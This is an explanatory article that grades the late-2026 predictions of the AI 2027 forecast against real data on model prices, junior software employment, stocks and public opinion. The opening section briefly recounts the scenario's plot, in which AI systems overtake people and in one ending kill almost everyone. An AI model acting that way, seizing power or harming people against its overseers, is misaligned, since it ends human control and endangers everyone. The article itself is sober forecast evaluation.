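# How AI 2027's forecast for late 2026 turned out: cheap models, junior coding jobs, stocks and protests

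## What the forecast said and how to grade it

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 through 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever real company is ahead. OpenBrain finishes a model called Agent-1 in late 2025, releases it in early 2026 and uses it to speed up its own research. During 2027, Agent-1's successors overtake people at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the AIs kill almost everyone and another in which OpenBrain slows down and probably keeps control.

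The chapter on late 2026 comes just before all this and is much less dramatic. In it, OpenBrain releases a cheap model, the job market for junior software engineers is in trouble, stocks are up 30% and 10,000 people protest in Washington. That period is nearly over as of early December 2026, so we can now grade the chapter's predictions.

### One path, and a fast one

AI 2027 calls its story "one of many possible futures", but it also says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that concrete predictions would let people judge later who was right. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

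The forecasters thought superhuman AI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but they were not confident it would, and their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the most likely year the modal year and defines the median as the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The median can be later than the modal year when the possible dates stretch far into the future. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication and that other team members had later ones. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four-fifths of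 the futures they could imagine.

That is a weak excuse for any miss in this chapter. AI 2027 described its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows", partly because 2026 was near and partly because the feedback from AI-driven research had not yet taken hold. For 2025 and 2026 it mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. It did not do this for share prices or street protests, so those parts of the chapter have less support than the quoted remark suggests.

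### The passage, claim by claim

The chapter "Late 2026: AI Takes Some Jobs" opens with OpenBrain releasing Agent-1-mini, which is "10x cheaper" than Agent-1 and easier to fine-tune (train further on examples from one task or business). The release also "blows the competition out of the water again", which is a claim about OpenBrain's lead, separate from the claim about price. Mainstream opinion shifts to "guess this is the next big thing".

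In AI 2027's scenario for late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The stock market "has gone up 30% in 2026", led by OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that have made the best use of AI assistants. The job market for junior software engineers "is in turmoil" because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, but people who can manage teams of AIs earn very well. Business gurus tell job seekers that knowing AI is the top skill for a resume. Many people fear for their jobs, and a protest against AI in Washington draws 10,000 people. OpenBrain also gets more work from the Department of Defense.

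That last sentence has two versions. On the scenario's website, the department "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" its contracting. In the copy that a user named Manuel posted to the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, the department only "quietly begins contracting". The sentences on the model, the jobs, the stocks and the protest are the same in both versions, so the difference doesn't affect their grading.

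AI 2027 presents the release of Agent-1-mini, the job turmoil, the market gain and the protest as true of the same months, without saying that the model causes the other three. It does attribute junior engineers' trouble to what "the AIs" can do, but that is a plural, not Agent-1-mini alone, and the protest follows a mention of fear about jobs. Each claim can therefore be wrong without making the others wrong. For instance, it would not count against the forecast if stocks had made their gains months before any cheap model appeared.

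### From a sentence to a verdict

Grading takes four steps, and the order matters:

1. Separate the claims, including those that share a sentence.
2. Fix a resolution criterion for each: the test that decides whether the claim came true, set before looking at the data.
3. Choose the measure, such as a price list, an employment series, a stock index or a crowd estimate.
4. Date the verdict.

A grader who looks at the data before choosing a measure can easily pick one that gives the answer they already expected. The risk is greater for claims whose wording is less specific about what to measure.

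| Claim | What the wording settles | What the grader must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | A tenfold price cut against the company's own main model; easier fine-tuning; a clear lead | Which real company and models to compare, and which price |
| Junior software engineers | Trouble for juniors, with AI as the reason; high pay for people who manage AIs | What counts as turmoil, and in which data |
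| Stocks | 30%, over calendar 2026, with AI companies in front | Which index, and whether to count dividends |
| Protest | 10,000 people, in Washington, against AI, in late 2026 | Whose count to trust, and how squarely the event has to be about AI |

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. It is *met* if it holds as worded, allowing for ordinary rounding. It is *partly met* if one separable part holds and another does not. It is *not met* if it fails the criterion. It *cannot be decided from the wording* if two sensible readings give opposite answers.

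"Turmoil" invites that fourth verdict because the word has no threshold, and a determined grader could find turmoil in almost any job market. A fairer grader would state the least that an ordinary reader would expect to see, then check several measures, not only the worst-looking one. The same problem arose with the 2025 chapters, in which AI 2027 predicted that companies would update their models "frequently". When its authors graded those chapters, they judged that this had happened, citing several OpenAI releases that were probably continuations of one base model. One reader commented that the scenario had never defined the word, and that they had taken it to mean retraining every day or week. Both readings were reasonable, but they lead to different grades.

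The forecast's exact numbers are also less settled than they look. Grading the 30% rise in stocks requires choosing an index and a closing date. Because the year has not ended, a verdict in early December also depends on how much further the index would have to rise. An index that has gained a fraction *g* so far must rise by another 1.30/(1 + *g*) − 1 to finish up 30%. If it were up 20% today, it would need another 8.3% in under four weeks, which is unlikely but possible. Even careful crowd counts are estimates, so a protest of 9,000 is too close to the forecast's 10,000 to decide the grade, while a protest of 1,000 would be a clear miss.

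### What an illustrative number can be held to

It would be unfair to treat the 30% as a bet by the authors. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland explained that the team chose what it thought most likely on the main points, then had to fill in many details that were each improbable. For example, he recalled giving the story's version of the AIs' goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

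Lifland also gave a reason for deliberately including some unlikely events. A story that always follows the most likely outcome will have too few surprises. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, such a story will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought the team had, if anything, included too few surprises. The chapter's 10,000-person protest may therefore be an example of what could happen rather than an estimate of the most likely crowd size.

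A miss on either the 30% stock market gain or the 10,000-person protest is weak evidence against the scenario as a whole, and a hit earns only modest credit. AI 2027 gives no probability for either number, so readers can't tell how surprised to be by the result. The numbers can fairly be judged on their rough size. Direction alone is too easy a test for stocks, which rise in most years, but a 30% gain is exceptional and a protest of 10,000 people takes a sizable movement, so both claims could turn out false. The exact wording should still be graded strictly. If the market rose by half as much, the 30% figure was wrong, regardless of why the scenario included it.

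### The authors' own grading

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored each measurable prediction by pace, with 1 meaning that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 that it moved half as fast. Averaging the scores within each category and then across categories gave roughly 65%. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. The project preferred the lowest figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. It judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

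Individual results varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025, a few months later than predicted.

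The weakest part of the forecast was uplift, the speed-up in research from AI. An uplift of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. AI Futures Project scored uplift well behind pace, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. The low score therefore reflects a lower starting point more than slower growth, and in August the group conceded that "pace" was not a natural way to describe it.

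A reader of the February post raised a more basic objection, that there was hardly any way to measure uplift. Only one study, a randomized trial by the evaluation group METR, had timed real work, and it found that experienced open-source developers took *longer* with early-2025 AI tools. The other evidence was people's own impressions, which the same trial had shown to be unreliable. An Anthropic staff survey that found a median twofold speed-up in coding also relies on impressions, and coding is only one part of research. The objection is a good one because everything the scenario has happen in 2027 depends on uplift.

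### Where in the story is December 2026?

Twenty months have passed since April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's speed, that equals 20 × 0.65 = 13 months in the scenario, which puts the real world at roughly its May 2026. At that pace, the events of the late-2026 chapter should arrive between about July and October 2027.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August and revised their estimate of the pace to 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, the same 20 months cover 14 to 18 months of the scenario, which reaches June to October 2026. The upper end just reaches the late 2026 chapter. They also graded the next two chapters in words. They called the early 2026 chapter, about coding automation, "very on-point", but thought the mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government merges its AI projects into one effort, looked like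 a miss. They did not grade any later chapters.

The conversion is of some use for the model release, since a technology that is running late may still arrive. It is almost useless for the stock forecast, which covers calendar year 2026 however slow AI progress is. A pace of 65% also doesn't turn a 30% gain into a 19.5% one. Share prices depend on investors' expectations, interest rates and much else, none of which the grading measured.

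Protests are even harder to convert, because a march depends on organizers and on whatever has lately made people angry. Of everything the AI Futures Project scored, the closest to a protest count is public salience, a survey measure of how much AI is on people's minds. In August the project named it as its biggest predictive error. The survey had shown no movement, although the forecasters thought AI was plainly more salient than a year before and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. In February they had listed what they would watch during 2026: uplift, revenues and valuations, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and other benchmarks. The list doesn't include a stock index, an employment series or a crowd count.

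The verdicts on the four claims therefore go by the calendar. Pace can help explain a miss, but it does not change the grade.

### What changed in November

The AI 2027 team grew more cautious during 2025, after the forecast was published. But the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 up to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

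The largest jump came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a figure that high below 4%. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

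With the new estimate, a single pace figure no longer fits every measure used for grading. Uplift had lagged behind the other measures, but the new estimate of it corresponds to about April 2027 in the story, while the August average corresponds to somewhere between June and October 2026. The new estimate covers one company and has a wide range, and its authors warned that they had published in a hurry. It also concerns the speed of research, so it doesn't make a 30% market gain or a large protest more likely to have happened by December.

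Some of the evidence from the same month points the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The scenario's figure was 111 times what OpenAI saw in practice and 114 times what Google saw, and the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October. AI can speed up research even if it reliably completes only short real-world tasks, provided much of the gain comes from many small pieces of work. But Naam's comparison is probably more relevant to the claim about junior engineers, because their jobs consist of real tasks.

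### Independent trackers

People outside the project have checked the scenario too, mostly its earlier chapters. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, a delay of about a month. Because those predictions were made only four or five months ahead, that delay means events moved at roughly 80% of the scenario's pace. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied AI 2027's timeline models before publication and expected slower progress. Looking back after a year, FutureSearch (2026) found many specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

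The most systematic effort to grade the forecast is a website that tracks 53 of its predictions. Its maker, who works on AI transformation in Hamburg and has no link to the forecast's authors, presented it in a LessWrong post, *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026). AI agents gather the evidence, and the maker approves each change of status by hand. At the time of the post, 14 predictions were confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The maker counted the first three groups as successes, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the predictions that were not yet testable would raise that to 61%. The maker stressed that risks, such as AI finding security holes by itself, were arriving ahead of schedule while most capability predictions ran late. The tracker has no separate verdicts on the late-2026 claims about jobs, stocks or the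 protest, and a rating of "on track" in the spring would not have settled them.

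## Has a model like Agent-1-mini been released?

Several AI companies released very cheap models in autumn 2026, and some of them easily meet the price in AI 2027's forecast. None gave its maker the clear lead that Agent-1-mini gives OpenBrain. To count as a real Agent-1-mini, a single model would have to pass four tests:

1. Its maker released it to the public in the second half of 2026.
2. It costs about a tenth as much as the same company's main model from earlier in the year.
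3. Customers can fine-tune it more easily than that main model.
4. Its release put the company clearly ahead of its competitors again.

The second test compares models from one company because a cheap model from a rival would only show that some companies charge less than others.

### Which real model matches Agent-1?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after several competitors have caught up with its previous model. In the copy of the scenario that Manuel posted, Agent-1 can program in practically every language and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly. It is bad at even simple tasks that take many steps, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before, and the scenario compares it to a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management.

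Agent-1 is above all a coding model, so the closest real model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had regained the lead in coding shortly before the year began, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The main alternative is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that it beat both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. But Gemini ranked only seventh for coding on Arena, where users compare models without knowing which is which. It also scored 40% on a test of agentic work, behind the 57% of Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

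Choosing a slightly earlier or later Opus would not change the price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) gives the same rates for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the three Opus models that followed by August: $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

### Price per token and cost per task

AI 2027 says "10x cheaper" without saying whether that means the price per token or the cost of a finished task. The two can differ a lot, because a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens to do the same work. Google said that Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its faster and usually cheaper line, often ran at less than half the cost of competing models. But *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* noted that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more than Gemini 3.1 Pro to run through the Intelligence Index.

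Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a job that requires reading 50,000 tokens and writing 10,000 costs 50 cents. Anthropic released a much cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on October 7. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), gives its price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At that price the same job costs one cent, a fiftieth as much. Even if Haiku wrote 90,000 tokens to finish the job, the bill would be 5 cents, a tenth of Opus 4.6's.

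Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, but the saving per task can be far smaller because the new model can use many more tokens. In Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*, a late-November comparison of the company's models, Haiku 5.5 cost 41 cents per Intelligence Index task at its highest effort setting, while Haiku 4.5 cost 53 cents. The extra tokens did improve the work, since the new model scored 36 and the old one 7. At its lowest effort setting, Haiku 5.5 still scored 19 and cost about 4 cents per task.

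Cost per task is the better measure, because customers pay for the whole job. But Artificial Analysis has no current figure for Opus 4.6, so that comparison has to use token prices.

### The cheap models of autumn 2026

The table shows three candidates at their highest effort settings, with scores and costs per task from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Intelligence Index score | Cost per task | Price per token against its maker's earlier main model |
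|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | $0.41 | 1/50 of Opus 4.6, or 1/10 for long prompts |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 | About 1/11 of Muse Spark |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 28 | $0.15 | 1/40 of GPT-5.6 Sol |

**Claude Haiku 5.5** passes the price test on either measure. For prompts over 100,000 tokens, its price rises fivefold to $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, which is still a tenth of Opus 4.6's price. Willison found that the same long prompt takes about 1.25 times as many tokens as it did with Haiku 4.5, which raises the effective price. If Haiku 5.5 also uses that many more tokens than Opus 4.6, it would be 40 times cheaper for short prompts rather than 50. Per task, it cost about a twenty-ninth as much as Opus 5, Anthropic's main model in the summer.

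The saving from switching from Haiku 4.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5 depends on prompt length. *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 90% of earlier requests were short enough to get the full 90% reduction, but the overall reduction was only about 75%. Long prompts became only 50% cheaper, so they must have made up more than a third of customers' spending.

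**Muse Ember** is often described as costing a fiftieth as much as Meta's Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* supports this, listing $0.14 per task for Ember and $6.95 for Wonder, both at maximum effort. However, Meta only introduced Wonder in October, so it can't stand in for a main model from earlier in the year. The comparison is also of cost per task, and no two Meta models differ by more than a factor of 10.7 in price per token. Most of the remaining gap comes from Ember using roughly a fifth as many tokens.

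The right comparison for Ember is Muse Spark, the line of models Meta sold before Wonder. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Muse Spark 1.3 at an unchanged $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens, about 11 times Ember's price. At maximum effort, Muse Spark 1.3 now scores 37 and costs $2.39 per task. Ember scores almost as high at a seventeenth of the cost per task, so it is the clearest real example of a company selling a much cheaper model that is nearly as capable.

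**GPT-6 Luna** continued a steep fall in OpenAI's prices. In late July, OpenAI cut the input price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens, Willison noted. GPT-6 Luna halved that to $0.10 in September. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol cost 40 times as much at the time, at $4 for input and $20 for output, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But Luna's score of 28 is the lowest of the three. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scores 38 at medium effort for nearly the same money, 17 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI*.

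Google's smaller models offer less support for the forecast. In July, Google priced a new small model above its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In November, its Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, 2026), far short of the 90% reduction in the forecast.

Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, undercut a competitor's model, but the forecast was about a company undercutting its own. The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If that is the cost per attempt and failed tasks have to be retried, the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Ergo then costs (0.10 / 0.65) ÷ (1 / 0.85) = 0.13 times as much as Opus 5.5 per success, or about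 an eighth.

Haiku 5.5 and Ember are cheap, and they are likely at least as capable as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use early in the year, but the index has since been made harder, so the scores can't be compared directly. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 in September at its second-highest effort setting, while even its highest setting scores only 37 on the current version. A score of 36 today therefore probably reflects more capability than 53 did then.

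As of December 5, 2026, the tests on release and price are both **met**.

### Can customers fine-tune them?

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are free to download). Customers can fine-tune a proprietary model only if its maker offers fine-tuning as a service.

Ergo has open weights, so customers can fine-tune it. Amazon's Nova Forge service already let companies customize a model by including their own data while it was still in training, as The Decoder reported. Meta's older Llama models had open weights, but *Life After Llama* described how Meta abandoned that strategy with Muse Spark. Ember is proprietary too, so customers have lost one way of adapting Meta's models.

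Anthropic's August price list has no charge for fine-tuning, but it predates Haiku 5.5, so it doesn't prove that customers can't fine-tune that model. GPT-6 Luna is also proprietary, and it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI offers fine-tuning for it or whether Google does for Gemini 4 Neon.

The fine-tuning test is **not met** because Ergo, the only candidate that clearly offers easy fine-tuning, hasn't passed the price test against Amazon's own main model.

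### Who was ahead in November?

Anthropic's most expensive model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the Intelligence Index in November with a score of 65 at maximum effort. It cost $26.54 per task, about 65 times as much as Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It must therefore have scored at least 59, the score of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so Anthropic led OpenAI by at most six points.

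The top-ranked model also changed several times. On September 9, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5.5 alone at the top on September 22. Google took first place in late October with Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic regained it in November with Fable 5.2.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. Few real companies have had a lead that long. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into its own index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Opus 5.5 held first place on the Intelligence Index for about one month.

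The forecast does no better if the real counterpart to Agent-1-mini only has to offer the best value for money, rather than the highest score, because no company had the cheap end of the market to itself. Ember and GPT-6.1 Terra offer similar scores for similar money, and cheap competition had come from China even earlier. Willison pointed to DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which scored 50 on an earlier version of the index for about 3 cents per task. Anthropic was catching up on price when it released Haiku 5.5, which exactly matched the price for short prompts that OpenAI had set for GPT-6 Luna two weeks before.

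The test on the lead is **not met**, so the claim about Agent-1-mini as a whole is **partly met**. AI 2027 correctly predicted that a model as good as the best coding model of early 2026 would soon cost a tenth as much or less. But it expected this to put one company ahead of the others, and several companies released such models within weeks of each other.

### From "hype" to "the next big thing"

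AI 2027 also predicts that the mainstream view will shift from expecting the AI hype to pass to accepting that AI is "the next big thing", although people will still disagree about how big. The number of people using AI fits that prediction. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, compared with about 800 million that Tech.eu reported for ChatGPT a year earlier. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

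People and companies are also paying for it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year before, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). But Fortune also reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

These figures measure how much people use AI, but the forecast was about what they say about it, and someone can use a chatbot every day and still think the industry is overhyped. The survey of public salience that the AI Futures Project checked in August had shown no change, even as use grew. The prediction came true if the "mainstream narrative" means whether people treat AI as something that will last, but the survey suggests it was wrong if the phrase means a measurable change in public opinion during 2026. The claim therefore **cannot be decided from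 the wording**, although the growth in use and revenue makes it hard to argue that AI is a fad.

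## Is the market for junior software engineers in turmoil?

US companies employ far fewer young software developers than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI is probably part of the reason. *AI 2027* was broadly right about that, but it was less accurate in saying that AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches and that people who manage teams of AIs are "making a killing".

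The junior market counts as in turmoil if junior software jobs have fallen by at least 10% while experienced engineers' jobs have held up, more than one kind of data supports this, and the trouble lasted into the second half of 2026. If experienced engineers had lost just as many jobs, it would be an ordinary tech slump. The degree claim counts as true only if AI can complete both the exercises and the long projects of an ordinary degree without a person rescuing it. The pay claim counts as true only if engineers who direct AIs earn at least 20% more than similar engineers who don't.

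### Young developers on the payroll

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Its records give each worker's age and job every month, while government surveys include too few young developers to track them reliably. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in these records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. In October 2026, a dashboard from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still showed large declines for that age group, along with modest declines for slightly older developers and growth for the rest.

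The economists' main study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), covers all occupations. It was first published in August 2025, and the newest version has data to June 2026. The economists ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then divided them into fifths. After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed jobs grew about 10%.

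The ADP study misses jobs at new firms because it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. It also leans toward large firms. If a graduate joins a new startup instead of a large company, that looks like a lost job in the data.

The starting date can also greatly change the result. The table shows how far young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations have fallen behind those in the least exposed fifth.

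| Starting point | Ground lost by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 17 percentage points |
| Mid-2020 | 30 percentage points |
| November 2022 | 18 percentage points |
| January 2026 | About 2 percentage points |

The first three figures come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The last is a rough estimate based on the shortfall they report, which grew by 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026, or about 2 points every five months.

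Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, so measuring from mid-2020 counts the end of that boom as damage. They had lost those gains by November 2022, so measuring from then gives nearly the same result as measuring from 2018–2019. Someone who measured from January 2026 would see a small decline and could reasonably call the market calm. AI 2027 describes the state of the market in late 2026, not a change during that year, so a starting point before ChatGPT is fairer. But the forecast deserves only modest credit, because much of the decline had already happened when it came out in April 2025.

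### What other measures show

**Official employment figures** look healthier. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.69 million software developers and 92,000 computer programmers in 2025. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, found that the number of coders is still growing, but The Decoder reported that the growth rate has nearly halved since ChatGPT's release. These totals include workers of all ages, so they could keep rising even if companies stopped hiring graduates.

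**Graduate unemployment** includes people who never found a first job and so don't appear in payroll records. The rate for recent graduates in all majors reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The New York Fed publishes a rate for computer science graduates, but that rate comes from an annual census survey, so even the newest figure can't cover late 2026. Neither rate counts trained programmers as unemployed if they gave up looking for programming work and took a job in a shop.

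**Job postings**, such as those on Indeed, offer some evidence against the forecast. A blog post by Overfield cites a New York Fed finding that postings for AI-exposed jobs began to fall before ChatGPT's release, with no clear gap between junior and senior hiring. However, not every posting results in a hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling.

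**Layoffs blamed on AI** rose sharply in November. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by an outplacement firm, recorded 75,321 announced job cuts that month. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times as many as in October, and for 142,393 between January and November, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026). But total announced cuts were down 41% from the year before, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026), and many of the companies that cited AI in November were insurers and makers of consumer products. Companies also have a motive to blame AI, since investors would rather hear about automation than about past overhiring.

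Layoffs are a poor measure of this claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies were hiring fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, but that young workers already in those jobs weren't leaving or losing them more often than before.

### Is AI the reason?

A weak economy would hurt juniors most, because they need someone to hire them. The US economy does show some signs of weakness. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment was only 4.0%, but it fell because people left the workforce, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). However, job openings reached 7.7 million in October, the most since May 2024, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into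 December* (2026). A general hiring freeze also wouldn't explain why employment grew for young people in jobs less exposed to AI.

**Interest rates** are a more serious rival explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and the drop for young workers in the most exposed jobs, compared with the least exposed, only changed from 17.9% to 17.8%. But their adjustment relies on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software companies. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. That argument may soon get weaker. Traders expected another rate rise in December 2026, and the yield on ten-year government bonds had reached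 5.08%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

Overhiring during the pandemic could also have left tech companies with too many engineers. A tax change in 2022 made matters worse by stopping companies from deducting the full cost of software development right away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed both explanations by leaving out computer occupations, then tech firms, and found much the same decline among the remaining young workers. This is good evidence that something wider is happening, but it excludes the software engineers in AI 2027's forecast, who could be suffering from AI, overhiring and the tax change all at once. The tax change is unlikely to explain the latest decline, because the gap kept growing after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

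Crane and Soto checked whether the slower growth in coding jobs was due to slowdowns in the industries where coders work, rather than to AI. They found that industry slowdowns didn't account for it, and concluded that something had hit coders specifically around the time ChatGPT came out. Both AI and the tax change would fit that description.

Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. The most exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18% decline shrank to 9%. After they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. AI may therefore be responsible for half the decline or less. But AI may be especially good at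 replacing what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

The study's estimates within firms have also become less certain. They compare young workers who are more and less exposed to AI at the same company, so that a company's bad year isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. Earlier versions of the study led with these estimates, which showed a relative decline of 13% and later 16%. The newest estimates still mostly point to a decline, but they depend more on how the economists process the data.

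The decline looks smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but 2 points in a large census survey. In professional, information and financial services, where many software engineers work, the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. ADP's data may therefore exaggerate the problem for young workers in general, but not by much for developers.

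### A test with Copilot

Raymond and Dillon's study came closest to an experiment. It covered 5,425 firms that already used GitHub Enterprise, a platform for managing code. GitHub had set the dates of their contract reviews before January 2023, when it launched a business version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. GitHub could use the reviews to sell Copilot, so some firms adopted it earlier than others because of their review dates, which were unrelated to their hiring plans.

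A review raised the share of firms using Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points and lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.087. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect on firms that adopted it because of a review was −0.087 ÷ 0.193 = −0.45, a 36% fall in hiring. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%. There was no detectable change in hiring of junior infrastructure engineers, who write less code, or of accountants or financial analysts.

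This is the best evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring, but it is imprecise. The true fall for junior software engineers could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 85%. The study also found no detectable change in the total number of technical workers after a year, and the people these firms didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere. But the study mostly measured the effects of AI tools from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

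Simpler comparisons give the opposite result. In Probabl's interview *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, the researcher Mar Carpanelli reported that firms with Copilot were 6.6% more likely to hire entry-level staff in a given month than similar firms without it. Raymond and Dillon also found slightly more software engineers at firms after they adopted Copilot, but those firms had already been growing. Growing companies probably buy more software and hire more people, so the comparison is weak evidence of Copilot's effect. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) has a similar problem. It uses the résumés of 65 million workers to compare firms that adopted AI with others, but firms choose when to adopt it.

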